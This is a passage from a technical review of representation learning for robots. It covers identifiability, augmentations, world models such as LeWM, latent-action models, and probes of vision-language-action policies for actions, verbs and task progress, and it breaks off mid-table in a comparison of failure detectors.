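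A world with factors *u* and camera *h* therefore produces the same images, equally often, as a world with factors *z* and camera *g*, so no number of unlabelled images can distinguish the two. Tipping the mug by one unit changes $u_1$ by 0.71 and $u_2$ by −0.71, so each new factor mixes tilt with brightness. An encoder that outputs *z* is therefore perfectly disentangled if the world's factors are *z*, but completely entangled if they are *u*. Locatello and colleagues extended the result to any distribution with a density and two or more independent factors, including those that a rotation would change.

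This rotation does a robot little harm. A linear probe recovers the tilt as $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and all distances stay the same, so the tilt is encoded and weighted as before. But if we instead turn each point by $z_1^2 + z_2^2$ radians, points farther from the origin turn further. The density is again unchanged, and a suitable function can still undo the twist, but the best linear probe explains only 4% of the variance in tilt. (Half the squared distance follows an exponential distribution, which makes the multiple correlation exactly 1/5.) Unlabelled data alone therefore can't guarantee even that the tilt is encoded.

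A real network is unlikely to learn such a twist. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally favour the true factors. One reason would be the preference for simple solutions that Huh and colleagues describe. But Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. Random starting points and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

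### How augmentations and time break the tie

Designers can rule out the mixed factors by choosing how to alter the images. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors behind an image into content, which stays the same in every altered copy, and style, which may change. Contrastive training matches the representations of copies of the same image, so the encoder can't use style. It also separates the representations of different images, which pushes the encoder to keep all the content. Under the paper's assumptions, the encoder recovers the whole block of content, up to an invertible transformation.

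In the two-factor example, suppose the designer alters only the brightness of close-up pictures of the mug. This changes $u_1$ and $u_2$ by equal amounts, so the only linear combination that stays fixed is $u_1 - u_2$, a multiple of the tilt. The encoder therefore has to keep tilt and drop brightness. If the designer rotates the pictures instead, tilt becomes style, so the encoder drops it and keeps brightness. The original pictures and the training objective are the same in both cases. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that people usually choose augmentations using domain knowledge, which "arguably constitutes a form of weak supervision".

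Their theorem also doesn't cover individual features within the content. If tilt and height are both preserved, the invertible transformation may mix them, possibly nonlinearly. A robot's representation could then contain all the information about the mug's tilt even though a linear probe recovers little of it.

Video can distinguish the two descriptions without a designer's alterations. Suppose the tilt changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames, while the lamp flickers, with a correlation of 0.1. The current tilt doesn't help predict the lamp's next brightness. But in the rotated pair, the correlation between $u_1$ now and $u_2$ in the next frame is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, so a learner that looks for factors that don't predict one another can reject that pair. If the tilt and lamp changed at the same rate, this correlation would be zero and the data would again fit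 either description. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite proofs that side information such as a time stamp can also identify factors that a camera mixes nonlinearly, provided the factors are independent once we know the time stamp. The tilt and height of a carried mug may not be independent in this way, because the same arm movements change both.

### What is enough for control?

A robot may not need the true factors, as long as its representation supports good actions. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls a representation sufficient if a robot can learn and express the best policy from it. The paper examines training objectives based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and finds that two popular ones can produce insufficient representations under mild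 assumptions.

An objective that relates the current state to later states while ignoring the action can miss information the robot needs. For example, a stove might have two buttons that swap functions at random before each press, and a light that shows which one heats the pan. If the robot presses buttons at random, the light alone doesn't help predict the pan's next temperature, so the encoder can discard it without doing worse on the objective. But the robot needs the light to choose the right button. Inverse dynamics, which predicts the action from the states before and after it, can fail too. A laptop that sits still helps little with that prediction, so the encoder may discard it even though the arm has to avoid it.

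Forward prediction measures how much the current state and the action together reveal about the next state. An encoder trained this way keeps the light, because the light and the button together predict the temperature. It also keeps the laptop, because the laptop's current position predicts its position in the next frame. This objective provides enough information for control in the setting that Rakelly and colleagues study, but it also rewards the encoder for encoding shadows, curtains and anything else with a predictable future.

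Lamb and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, aim to learn something much smaller, the control-endogenous state. This is the part of the world that the robot's actions can affect, together with whatever the robot needs to know to predict those effects. Everything else counts as exogenous noise. Their method, AC-State, trains a network to take two observations several steps apart and recover the first action between them. Among the encoders that do this equally well, it selects the one with the fewest distinct states.

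The several steps matter because a model trained on only one step can give distant positions the same code and still identify every action correctly. In an experiment with a robot arm, the one-step model merged three separate positions. An autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the image, also failed, while AC-State recovered the arm's state perfectly. However, most household robots meet few of the conditions for the guarantee. The conditions listed in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) include finitely many states and actions, deterministic effects, and noise that doesn't depend on what the robot does.

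### Controllable is not the same as relevant

A cat is asleep on a chair beside the table, out of the arm's reach. In all the training videos, it stays asleep whatever the arm does, so by the definition above it is exogenous noise. Because AC-State selects the smallest encoder, it will drop the cat if it works as intended. But the owner may want the robot to put pans down quietly while the cat is asleep. The best action then depends on the cat, so a representation that contains everything needed to predict the arm's effects is insufficient, in the sense of Rakelly and colleagues, for the owner's reward.

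More varied data might help. If some videos showed a dropped pan waking the cat, the data would include the cat's sleep among the things the robot can affect. But such videos are probably rare, because the operators who steer robots for training videos usually try not to drop pans.

A bystander's discomfort is harder to classify. It may come from a bad day at work, which would make it exogenous. But it may also grow when the arm swings too close, which violates the condition that noise must not depend on the robot's actions, so the guarantee no longer applies. The encoder can still drop the discomfort without getting worse at inferring what the robot did, because the arm's positions are a better clue than the bystander's face. The arm's shadow, by contrast, moves with every action, but few people care about it.

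### Keeping everything or choosing what to lose

A representation that is sufficient for every possible reward would avoid such losses, but it would have to keep every difference the sensors record. Suppose an encoder gives the same representation to two scenes, *s* and *s′*, that the sensors can distinguish. We can define a reward that favors stopping in *s* and carrying on in *s′*. Any policy that reads only the representation must behave the same way in both scenes, so it can't be best in both, and the representation isn't sufficient for that reward.

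An encoder that has to work for every possible reward might as well output the raw image, and people would then have to teach the robot which differences matter. To discard anything safely, designers have to rule out some rewards, which requires knowing what people might want. Designers who use an augmentation that removes brightness are assuming that nobody will ask the robot to dim the lights. If they keep only the control-endogenous state, they are assuming that nobody will ask it to let the cat sleep.

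If people mostly care about things that leave traces in many places, as spilled coffee does, then under the natural abstraction hypothesis a learner could discard the rest without human labels. But some things people care about leave very little trace. A bystander's unease, for example, may show for only half a second on one face.

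## What do world models and latent-action models keep and drop?

Whether an encoder keeps a detail as small as a half-second look of unease depends on how much losing that detail would raise the training loss. The loss measures errors in pixels, predicted representations or recovered actions, and none of these errors increases just because a person minds something. Recent experiments show that robot models can lose even the positions of the objects they have to push.

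### What it costs to drop a feature

The cost is easiest to work out for reconstruction. Suppose an encoder compresses each kitchen image into a few numbers, from which a decoder rebuilds the image. If the encoder drops a feature, the decoder can do no better than paint the feature's average appearance. The squared error per image then rises by about

$$\text{cost} = n \cdot \sigma^2,$$

where *n* is the number of pixels the feature affects and σ is how much it typically changes their brightness. If the mug's tilt changes 200 pixels by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropping it costs 200 × 0.01 = 2. If a shadow changes 20,000 pixels by 0.05, dropping it costs 20,000 × 0.0025 = 50. An encoder with room for only one of them will keep the shadow. With more room it can keep both, so the size of the representation matters too.

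Other losses weight the same features differently. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) shows this with artificial observations of 102 numbers each. Two of the numbers are a position that shifts by the chosen action at every step, and the other 100 are fresh random noise. All 102 vary by about the same amount, so training an encoder on reconstruction doesn't favour the position. The reconstruction encoder recovered the position only when its representation was nearly as large as the observation. A contrastive encoder, trained to match each representation and action with the representation that follows, kept almost nothing except the position, because the noise can't be predicted. Its error in recovering the position was about a hundred times smaller than the reconstruction encoder's.

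In this example, the predictable feature is also the one the researchers want. In a kitchen, the things people care about can be hard to predict. A guest may reach across the table at any moment, and people care a great deal that the robot doesn't hit her arm.

### A world model that lost its objects

LeWM, short for LeWorldModel, is a small JEPA world model that Maes and colleagues released in 2026. It trains its encoder and predictor together, without a pretrained vision system, and represents each image by 192 numbers. Its loss has two terms:

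$$\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

The first term is the error in predicting the next representation from recent representations and actions. The regulariser *R* prevents collapse by pushing representations of different images towards a round Gaussian cloud. But Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* that the regulariser doesn't specify which aspects of the physical state the representation should retain. Encoding the objects' colours, for example, could satisfy both terms, since colours differ between scenes and never change within one.

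*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner et al., 2026) describes a setting in which this freedom causes the model to fail. On PushT, a standard test in which a disc pushes one large T-shaped block into place, LeWM succeeded in 98% of trials. The researchers also built SLIM, a four-level test with several small objects and two coloured zones. The easiest level only requires moving the pusher to a zone. The other three require pushing a particular object to a zone in a straight line, with some steering, and over a long distance, respectively. LeWM trained on 10,000 SLIM episodes succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. A scripted controller that could read the true positions solved every scene on the first three levels and 28% on the last.

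Strohm and colleagues used probes to trace the failure to the encoder. They trained a small nonlinear network, a more lenient test than a linear probe, to locate the pusher from LeWM's representation. Its average error was 163 pixels in a frame 512 pixels wide, about the same as always guessing the average position. It did no better with the objects. The model's predictions also hardly depended on the action. Across 1,000 random plans, the estimated distance to the goal varied by only about 0.1%, which gave the planner almost no basis for choosing between them.

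Strohm and colleagues attribute this to how little of the picture responds to actions. Under the same random actions, 0.37% of the frame changes per step in SLIM, compared with 0.64% in PushT. The objects account for most of the gap. Over 25 steps, PushT's block typically moves 27 pixels, while a SLIM object moves 1.1 because SLIM's small pusher rarely hits anything. An encoder trained on SLIM can therefore ignore the pusher and objects with little increase in prediction loss. Stillness in the training videos can't explain the difference, since SLIM's objects are all still in only 33% of recorded steps, compared with 54% for PushT's block.

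### Making the action costly to ignore

To repair the model, Strohm and colleagues added an inverse-dynamics loss. A small network *h* has to recover the action from two successive representations, and also from a current representation and the predicted next one:

$$\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2 + \lVert h(\mathrm{sg}(z_t), \hat{z}_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2.$$

If the encoder drops the pusher, *h* can't infer which way the pusher moved, and both errors stay high. With this loss, the probe's error fell to 8.5 pixels for the pusher and 15 for the objects. The drop for the objects is surprising, because the action doesn't determine where they are.

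Average success rose from 0.003 to 0.35. The repaired model solved 99% of the navigation trials, 24% of the straight pushes, 16% of the steered pushes and none of the long pushes. The straight pushes are weak evidence that the model uses the goal, since moving in one fixed direction without looking at the goal can solve 20% of them. That strategy solves none of the steered pushes, so the model's 16% there must come from using the goal, though the scripted controller solves 100%.

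Several controls show that most of the gain comes from changing the encoder. When the researchers shuffled the actions within each training batch, so that *h* received the same actions paired with the wrong transitions, success stayed at 0.002 on average. This rules out the extra network and computation as the cause. Success was 0.010 with only the loss on predicted representations and 0.298 with only the loss on the encoder's own representations.

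Switching to a better pretrained encoder didn't solve the problem either. With a frozen DINOv2, the image encoder without language input mentioned earlier, the model succeeded in 4.8% of trials, or 16.3% with the inverse-dynamics loss. Because DINOv2 was frozen, the loss could adjust only a thin layer that compresses its output from 384 numbers to 192, and could not change what DINOv2 extracted from the image.

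The researchers also varied how much of the frame responds to actions, while keeping the amount of training data fixed.

| SLIM version | Frame changed per step | LeWM success | Success with inverse-dynamics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35% | 0.005 | 0.323 |
| Objects with twice the radius | 0.36% | 0.000 | 0.335 |
| Lighter objects, larger and faster pusher | 1.10% | 0.100 | 0.558 |
| Light objects, even larger pusher | 1.65% | 0.530 | 0.595 |

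Larger objects alone didn't help, because the pusher still rarely hit them. Planning with the unmodified model began to work once more of the frame responded. Each entry comes from a single training run, and the last two versions are slightly easier even for random actions, but that accounts for only about 4% success. The percentage is not a universal threshold, since LeWM easily solves PushT, which scores 0.57% in the same measurement, but mostly fails on the SLIM version at 1.10%.

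Another result is a reason not to read too much into the percentage. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) replaced LeWM's camera images with simulated laser scans. On PushT, only about 0.5% of the points in a scan lie on anything that moves, and about 98% lie on the ground. The model still succeeded in 83.6% of trials, close to the 86.4% they measured for the image version. This may be because the scans contain no colour and little else that varies between scenes. The regulariser requires the representations to differ, and the positions of the moving parts may be the main difference the model can encode. If so, the model may drop a small feature mainly when other features vary enough to satisfy the regulariser, as they can in a cluttered kitchen.

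### Readable positions and poor plans

Recovering the positions did not always lead to good plans. When Strohm and colleagues increased the encoder from 5.5 million to 22 million parameters, the inverse-dynamics loss again made the predictions sensitive to actions, but the success rate reached only 3.3%. The probe's error for the objects was 72 pixels, better than guessing but much worse than with the smaller encoder. Both encoders trained for equally long, so the larger one may have needed more training.

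Of 28 trained models, all those whose predictions hardly responded to actions failed to plan. Success rates among the others ranged from 1% to 83%. Low sensitivity to actions is therefore a useful warning sign, but sensitivity alone doesn't show that a planner will use the representation well.

The weight of the added loss also matters. At a tenth of its normal weight, the loss made predictions about as sensitive to actions as it did at full weight. Yet the pusher reached the right place in only 41% of navigation trials, and steered pushing, which requires moving another object to the right place, succeeded in 1%. At three tenths, navigation succeeded in every trial, but steered pushing, which needed a much larger weight, succeeded in only 7%.

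### Physical state that does survive

World models of this kind keep some physical information. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu et al., 2026) probed LeWM on OGBench-Cube, a simulation in which a robot arm moves a cube. On held-out episodes, linear probes predicted how far the gripper was open with a correlation of 0.93 and the joint angles with a correlation of 0.71. The encoder was trained without labels for either quantity. This is good evidence that a model can learn to encode physical state by predicting the next representation, at least for a robot arm in view.

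The same encoder almost completely lost the gripper's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis. Neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe reached a correlation above 0.11. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss didn't make yaw easier to read, although that loss had made the pusher recoverable in SLIM. Frozen DINOv2 features reached about 0.5. When Yan and colleagues instead trained the encoder to predict the robot's own measured state, including joint angles and gripper pose, the correlation rose to 0.94.

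A robot can do well even when its gripper's yaw, the direction it is turned, can't be read from the robot's representation. After long training on the full data, a planner built on LeWM's representation reached the goal in 89.7% of trials. The extra training on physical state helped most when the planner had little time to learn, raising success from 80.7% to 95.0% after five passes through the data. A success rate near 90% is therefore weak evidence that the representation captures yaw. People may care a great deal about yaw, for instance when a robot hands them a knife and the handle should face them.

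Liu and colleagues found another sign that LeWM's representation is narrow. In the same cube task, they measured how many independent directions account for 95% of the change in the representation over time. LeWM needed 17 directions out of a possible 192. A model trained with inverse dynamics instead of the regulariser needed about 30, and adding measured physical state to the targets raised this to 33. But models with more directions didn't always plan better.

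| Training | Two-room navigation | Arm reaching | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |
| Inverse dynamics | 94% | 63% | 83% | 85% |
| Inverse dynamics and physical state | 100% | 85% | 98% | 87% |

Inverse dynamics alone did worse than LeWM on reaching and PushT. A model can evidently learn which action led from one image to the next without learning where everything is. Measured state supplies that missing information and is readily available in simulation. A real arm also records its own joint angles, but its sensors don't measure how full a mug is. Even if probes recover joint angles well, we can't infer from this whether a model registers hazards such as a hot pan.

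### Latent actions in front of a moving background

Latent-action models learn from video without a record of the robot's actions, so their training loss can't directly reward them for finding the true action. LAPO, a latent-action method by Schmidt and Jiang, minimizes the squared error of the reconstructed next frame, $\lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$. The latent action it learns therefore needs to describe whatever changed most in the pixels. If only the robot moves, its action describes the change compactly, but if a film is playing behind the robot, the film can account for much more of the change.

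Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested this with a simulated running cheetah, walker, hopper and humanoid. They recorded 5,000 trajectories for each and added moving background videos, camera shake and changes in the body's colour. They then used a linear probe to try to recover the true action from the code, and LAPO's codes did poorly. Researchers usually restrict the code to a small set of values so that it can't just copy the next frame. Removing this restriction made the codes much better on clean videos but hardly any better on videos with distractions. Nikulin and colleagues argue that a tight restriction may even favour the background, if the background explains the change between frames more easily than the action does.

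Their improved version, LAOM, made the codes eight times better by the probe's error, close to the quality on clean videos. It differs from LAPO in several ways:

- The network infers the code from frames up to ten steps apart, which alone doubled the quality.
- The code has 8,192 numbers instead of 128, which improved it by a further factor of 2.5.
- The model predicts the next frame's representation, so the code no longer has to account for every pixel.
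- Random shifts, rotations and changes of perspective stabilise the training.

The larger code has room for both the robot and the background, but it doesn't help the model tell them apart. Nikulin and colleagues say that, without labels, the best one can hope for is a code that describes the whole change, from which a probe can pick out the action. They also used the true actions to choose the training settings, so the eightfold gain is closer to an upper limit than to what unlabelled video alone would give.

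The extra content makes these codes less useful for controlling a robot. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the codes, then used a small number of labelled trajectories to translate its output into real actions. LAOM at best doubled LAPO's performance, and did only slightly better than a policy trained directly on those few labelled trajectories. The action had become much easier to find in the code, but a policy trained to reproduce the code also had to reproduce much of the information about the background.

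The researchers then used the same labels earlier, training LAOM to also predict the true action wherever a label was available while it learned its codes from all the videos. Labels for 2.5% of the data raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average. The resulting policies recovered 44% of the performance of a policy trained with every action labelled. Cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them.

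The labels didn't completely remove the background from the model. Nikulin and colleagues trained a decoder on the model's representations of single frames, and it could reconstruct the background videos whether or not the model had used labels. This shows that the frame representations contain the background. We infer that the codes contain it too from their poor probe results and from the way they improve with size. By contrast, a multi-step inverse-dynamics model trained only on true actions dropped the background and the body's colour, as the theory of control-endogenous state predicts.

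Dropping the background counts as success in this benchmark because the films have nothing to do with the task. In a home, the same training could lead a model to discard information about a child running towards the table, or about the sleeping cat in the earlier example.

### Sharp pictures and unreadable actions

Researchers have often judged video world models by how closely their predicted frames match the real ones. Yeom and colleagues tested whether this measure also indicates how well a representation encodes the robot's action. They compared ten encoders and world models on LIBERO. For each one, they trained a small nonlinear probe to recover the arm command and scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. Some of the models don't produce images, so they trained a decoder to draw images from those models'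 representations and measured picture quality in the same units for all ten.

The models with the sharpest pictures had an R² of zero or below. Five others had picture quality within 0.7 decibels of one another, but their R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.84. The table gives R² for six of the encoders, before and after further training with an inverse-dynamics loss.

| Encoder | Original training | R² before | R² after |
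|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Predict representations of hidden video | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| VideoMAE | Fill in hidden video pixels | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Web-DINO | Compare images | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| SigLIP 2 | Match images with text | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| SDXL VAE | Reconstruct images | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Cosmos-1 tokenizer | Reconstruct images | −0.36 | −0.29 |

Models trained to reconstruct pixels can still keep information about the action, as VideoMAE does. A plausible reason is that VideoMAE has to fill in large missing parts of a video, which is easier if it represents motion, while an image autoencoder can reconstruct each frame without relating it to the next. This is not proven, because the encoders also differ in size, architecture and training data.

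Rotation separated the encoders most clearly. Web-DINO and SigLIP 2 retained a fair amount about where the gripper was moving, but even after the extra training, the probe predicted its rotation less accurately than always guessing the average would have. For someone carrying coffee, rotation is the more worrying information to lose, because a small turn of the wrist can empty the mug, while sliding it a few centimetres sideways changes many pixels but usually does no harm.

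The scores in the table come from only 4 of the 26 held-out test tasks. On all 26, the original V-JEPA 2's R² fell from 0.449 to −0.006. The probe on the original model also failed when images were noisy or blurred. Under the worst disturbance, its R² dropped from 0.40 to −4.66, while R² after inverse-dynamics training was still 0.56. A claim that an encoder "encodes the action" may therefore hold only for the tasks and image conditions tested.

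A matched comparison on all 26 tasks gives firmer evidence for the effect of the loss. Yeom and colleagues trained copies of the same encoder with correct actions and with actions shuffled among transitions of the same task. R² was higher with correct actions, by 0.84 for V-JEPA 2, 0.58 for VideoMAE and 0.10 for Web-DINO. On the original four tasks, shuffled actions even reduced V-JEPA 2's score from 0.455 to 0.184. As in SLIM, the improvement depends on pairing each change with the right action.

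What a representation keeps also depends on the network's other inputs. Yeom and colleagues trained two video-generation models that differed only in whether they received the robot's actions as input. The model that received the actions represented them worse, with an R² of −0.32 compared with 0.26 for the other model. This is likely because a network that gets the action directly can predict the next frame without keeping traces of the action in its visual features.

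Features from which actions can be read helped a robot policy in only some tests. The team trained π0.5, the VLA described earlier, to predict the features of various encoders as an additional task. Predicting features from two models trained on inverse dynamics raised success from 8% to 23 or 24% in a test of long tasks with moved objects. But across all the altered conditions, the best average was 69.0%, compared with 68.7% without the additional task, and most results come from a single training run.

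### Distinctions that people mark with verbs

Verbs are closer to the distinctions people make than pusher positions and arm commands, which a robot needs whether or not people care about them. Someone who writes "push the can" instead of "move the can" has noticed something about how the arm moved it. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a VLA preserves such distinctions when it turns movements into discrete codes. Many VLAs use these codes because their language model can then predict actions the same way it predicts words.

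Li and colleagues used 27,271 recordings from BridgeV2, in which people steered a real robot arm and described the task in their own words. The descriptions contained 17 common verbs. To estimate how much each kind of record reveals about the verb, they trained classifiers and measured how far these reduced the uncertainty about it, which started at 2.72 bits. The arm's movements reduced it by 1.26 bits, images of the first and last moments by 1.48, and both together by 1.54. Most of what distinguishes these verbs is therefore visible in the result, and the movements add only about 0.06 bits. Adding the movements to the images helped with "push" but not with "fold".

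Li and colleagues then replaced the continuous movements with three common kinds of code. One divides each number's range into intervals, another (FAST) compresses the movement's frequencies, and a third (a VQ-VAE) learns a set of codes by reconstructing the movement. All three carried less information about the verb than the original movement, and stronger compression generally lost more. As with the mug's tilt and the shadow, this happens because reconstruction error measures numerical differences. Two movements can be numerically close even though people use different verbs for them, and a large difference in the arm's path may not change the verb.

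The remedy, called SALT, trains the same kind of learned code as the VQ-VAE but adds a loss term that penalizes losing these distinctions. A frozen language model receives the codes for a whole recording and has to produce the instruction that the person wrote. If the codes for flipping and turning are the same, the language model can't predict which word the person used, and the loss rises. The team then trained the same small VLA with each kind of code and tested it in 96 simulated trials.

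| Action code | Reconstruction error | Verb accuracy | Average score per verb (F1) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous movement | – | 58.0% | 53.0 | – |
| FAST | 0.113 | 50.7% | 30.3 | 31.2% |
| VQ-VAE | 0.080 | 54.5% | 37.3 | 42.7% |
| SALT | 0.088 | 58.7% | 39.1 | 71.9% |

SALT's codes reconstruct movements slightly less well than the VQ-VAE's, but the robot succeeded far more often with them. Of one SALT code's uses, 98% were in recordings described by the verb "flip". Another code was used both for "turn" and for the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes the same kind of movement without using that word.

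SALT closes only a small part of the gap in F1 score between the VQ-VAE and the continuous movement, although it seems to recover all the accuracy that the codes had lost. The F1 score in the table gives every verb the same weight. Accuracy doesn't, and "move" and "put" make up 65% of the recordings, so a classifier can have high accuracy while doing badly on rare verbs. Rare verbs also contribute little to the language loss.

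The VQ-VAE and SALT policies differ only in the added loss, so the comparison isolates its effect. It doesn't show that better verb information caused the higher success rate, and Li and colleagues leave that question open. Their instructions also record only what the person chose to write down. If people describe a steady and a shaky delivery of the mug with the same sentence, the language loss doesn't train the codes to distinguish them.

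## What does it prove that task progress can be read from a robot policy?

A person watching a robot carry a mug keeps track of how far along the task is and notices when the robot gets stuck. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a comparable quantity inside π0.5, the Physical Intelligence VLA described earlier, and a linear probe could read it with an R² of 0.95. That number alone proves fairly little, but the paper also tested whether the reading depends on the instruction and whether changing it changes the robot's actions. These tests make the paper useful for working out what probes can establish.

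The team used a copy of π0.5 trained further on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate, and 500 demonstrations of each. For step *t* of a successful demonstration that lasts *T* steps, they defined task progress as

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{t}{T},$$

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. This is the share of time remaining, and computing it takes only a clock. The probe, $p(z) = w \cdot z + b$, reads *z*, the average of a layer's representations over all image patches and words.

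### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

People can mean three different things when they say that a network represents a feature, and Bhardwaj and colleagues give each a name and a test. Suppose the feature *q* is the height of the object that the instruction names. It is weakly decodable if the probe's average error on new observations $x_k$ of the familiar kind,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lvert p(z(x_k)) - q(x_k) \rvert,$$

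is small. If every training instruction names the red mug, a probe that always gives the red mug's height passes this test.

Strong decodability rules out that shortcut. Let $x'_k$ be the same observation with a change that should alter *q*, such as an instruction that names the blue bowl instead. The feature is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, also has a small error on the changed inputs. The red-mug probe fails this test because it still outputs the mug's height.

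Steerability concerns what the policy does with the signal. Researchers shift the representation along the probe's weights:

$$\tilde{z} = z(x) + \frac{q(x') - q(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Dividing by $\lVert w \rVert^2$ makes the probe's output change by exactly the desired amount. The feature is steerable if the policy's actions from $\tilde{z}$ are close to its actions from the real changed input $x'$. For example, if the shift raises the probe's estimate of a mug's height by ten centimetres, the arm should reach ten centimetres higher.

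Both kinds of decodability are evidence that the policy encodes a feature, one stronger than the other, and steerability is evidence that the policy uses it. None of the three tests measures whether the policy gives the feature the same weight people do.

### How well the probe reads progress

If the steps of a demonstration are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of about 6% of the demonstration's length. Always guessing the midpoint would give a typical error of 29%. Progress is therefore weakly decodable on familiar tasks.

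A probe may simply memorise its labels. To check for this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes of increasing size, from a linear one to a network with 1,024 hidden units, on the true labels and again on the same labels in random order. The probes trained on the true labels did much better at every size, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else in the scene, including the arm's position, so a probe that predicts the time from the arm's position alone would also pass this control.

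A second control was a linear probe trained directly on the raw observations of 50 demonstrations in which the robot adds a condiment to a dish. On 100 demonstrations from outside the training distribution, the probe on π0.5's representation reached an R² of 0.81, while the probe on raw observations reached −2,628, with predictions far outside the range from 0 to 1. This shows that the network arranges the information in a useful way, but the comparison is uneven because a linear formula with a weight for every pixel can fail badly when trained on only 50 demonstrations. A probe trained on the arm's pose alone would be a better comparison.

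Progress is harder to read on tasks the probe wasn't trained on. With eight training tasks, the best choice of tasks gave an R² of about 0.85 on the remaining ones. The average over all choices levelled off at around 0.37 from three training tasks onwards, and some choices gave negative values. The paper's summary that a single probe "generalizes to unseen tasks" fits the best choices much better than the typical one.

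The team also tested when in training the signal appears. They probed PaliGemma, the image-and-text model on which π0.5 is built, before it had seen any robot data, and π0.5 before and after its training on VLABench. They could read progress from all three, but clearly better from the robot-trained models. The paper's abstract emphasizes that progress is readable even without robot training, while its results section emphasizes the improvement and concludes that large-scale robot training establishes the feature. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, reports an R² of 0.69 for PaliGemma and 0.83 for π0.5 on successful simulated runs. Most of what the probe can read was evidently available without robot training. But PaliGemma learned from images paired with text, so captions may explain part of both figures.

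### What the label leaves out

The probe may well be reading the arm's pose. In most demonstrations of the fruit task, the arm starts at rest, reaches out, closes on the fruit, lifts it and lowers it onto the plate, so its position roughly indicates how much time has passed. That position is also easy to recover from such models. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four VLAs, including π0.5, and recovered the gripper's position with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00. The robot's upcoming commands were harder to recover.

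Even if we could read τ perfectly, we would learn little about whether the task is going as people want. Suppose a demonstrator stops the arm for half the recording to let a child pass. The label may fall from 0.75 to 0.25 during the pause, although the mug hasn't moved. Two demonstrations that end with the mug on the table also get the same labels even if coffee spills halfway through one of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their definition conflates elapsed time with completion, and that a better one would need labels for completion.

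Some labels are closer to how a person would describe a scene, at least in simulation. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained probes on all 33 hidden states of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, to predict statements such as "the bowl is on the plate", "the drawer is open" and "the robot has grasped the bowl". Accuracy was above 90% for most layers, but accuracy is hard to interpret when a statement is nearly always false. The team removed statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but a statement that is true in 2% of frames stays in, and a probe that always answers "no" is right about it 98% of the time.

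The data were also very uniform. They came from 50 successful episodes in which the robot always put one of two black bowls on the same plate, and only the bowls changed position between tasks. Lu and colleagues say this made probing much easier. The relations they chose matter more to people than time remaining does, but the test can't rule out that the probes detected a stage of a repeated routine instead.

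### Detecting a stuck robot and missing a spill

Time remaining has a practical use as an alarm. If $\bar{T}$ is the usual duration of the task, Bhardwaj and colleagues compute

$$V(t) = p(z_t) - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar{T}}\right)$$

and raise the alarm when *V* passes a threshold. A robot that gets stuck at the halfway point still has a reading of 0.5 after three quarters of the usual time, when the expected value is 0.25, so *V* is 0.25. The detector needs no examples of failure.

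The first test of the progress detector used episodes in which the camera images were blurred, recoloured, partly covered or made noisy from some point on. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed episode gets a higher alarm score than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. The progress detector scored 0.960. SAFE-MLP, a detector trained on labelled examples, scored 0.894 when the kind of disturbance was new to it. On new tasks, SAFE-MLP did better, scoring 0.917 to the progress detector's 0.851.

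These scores may overstate how well the detector identifies a stalled task. It takes its input from the first layer of the language model, so blurring the image changes that input directly. Its progress estimate also stops advancing as soon as the disturbance begins, before the robot has had much time to fall behind, so the altered pixels alone could produce part of the effect.

The follow-up used genuine failures. In simulation, the detector scored 0.909 on 600 runs, half of which failed. With false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it caught 64% of failures by the end of the episode. The team then ran six tasks 20 times each on a real arm and scored how well each detector separated the moments after a failure from normal ones. The table also includes FAIL-Detect, a rival detector that uses the same internal representations but flags those that look unusual compared with successful runs.

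| Task | Progress probe | Progress probe, task left out of training | FAIL-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
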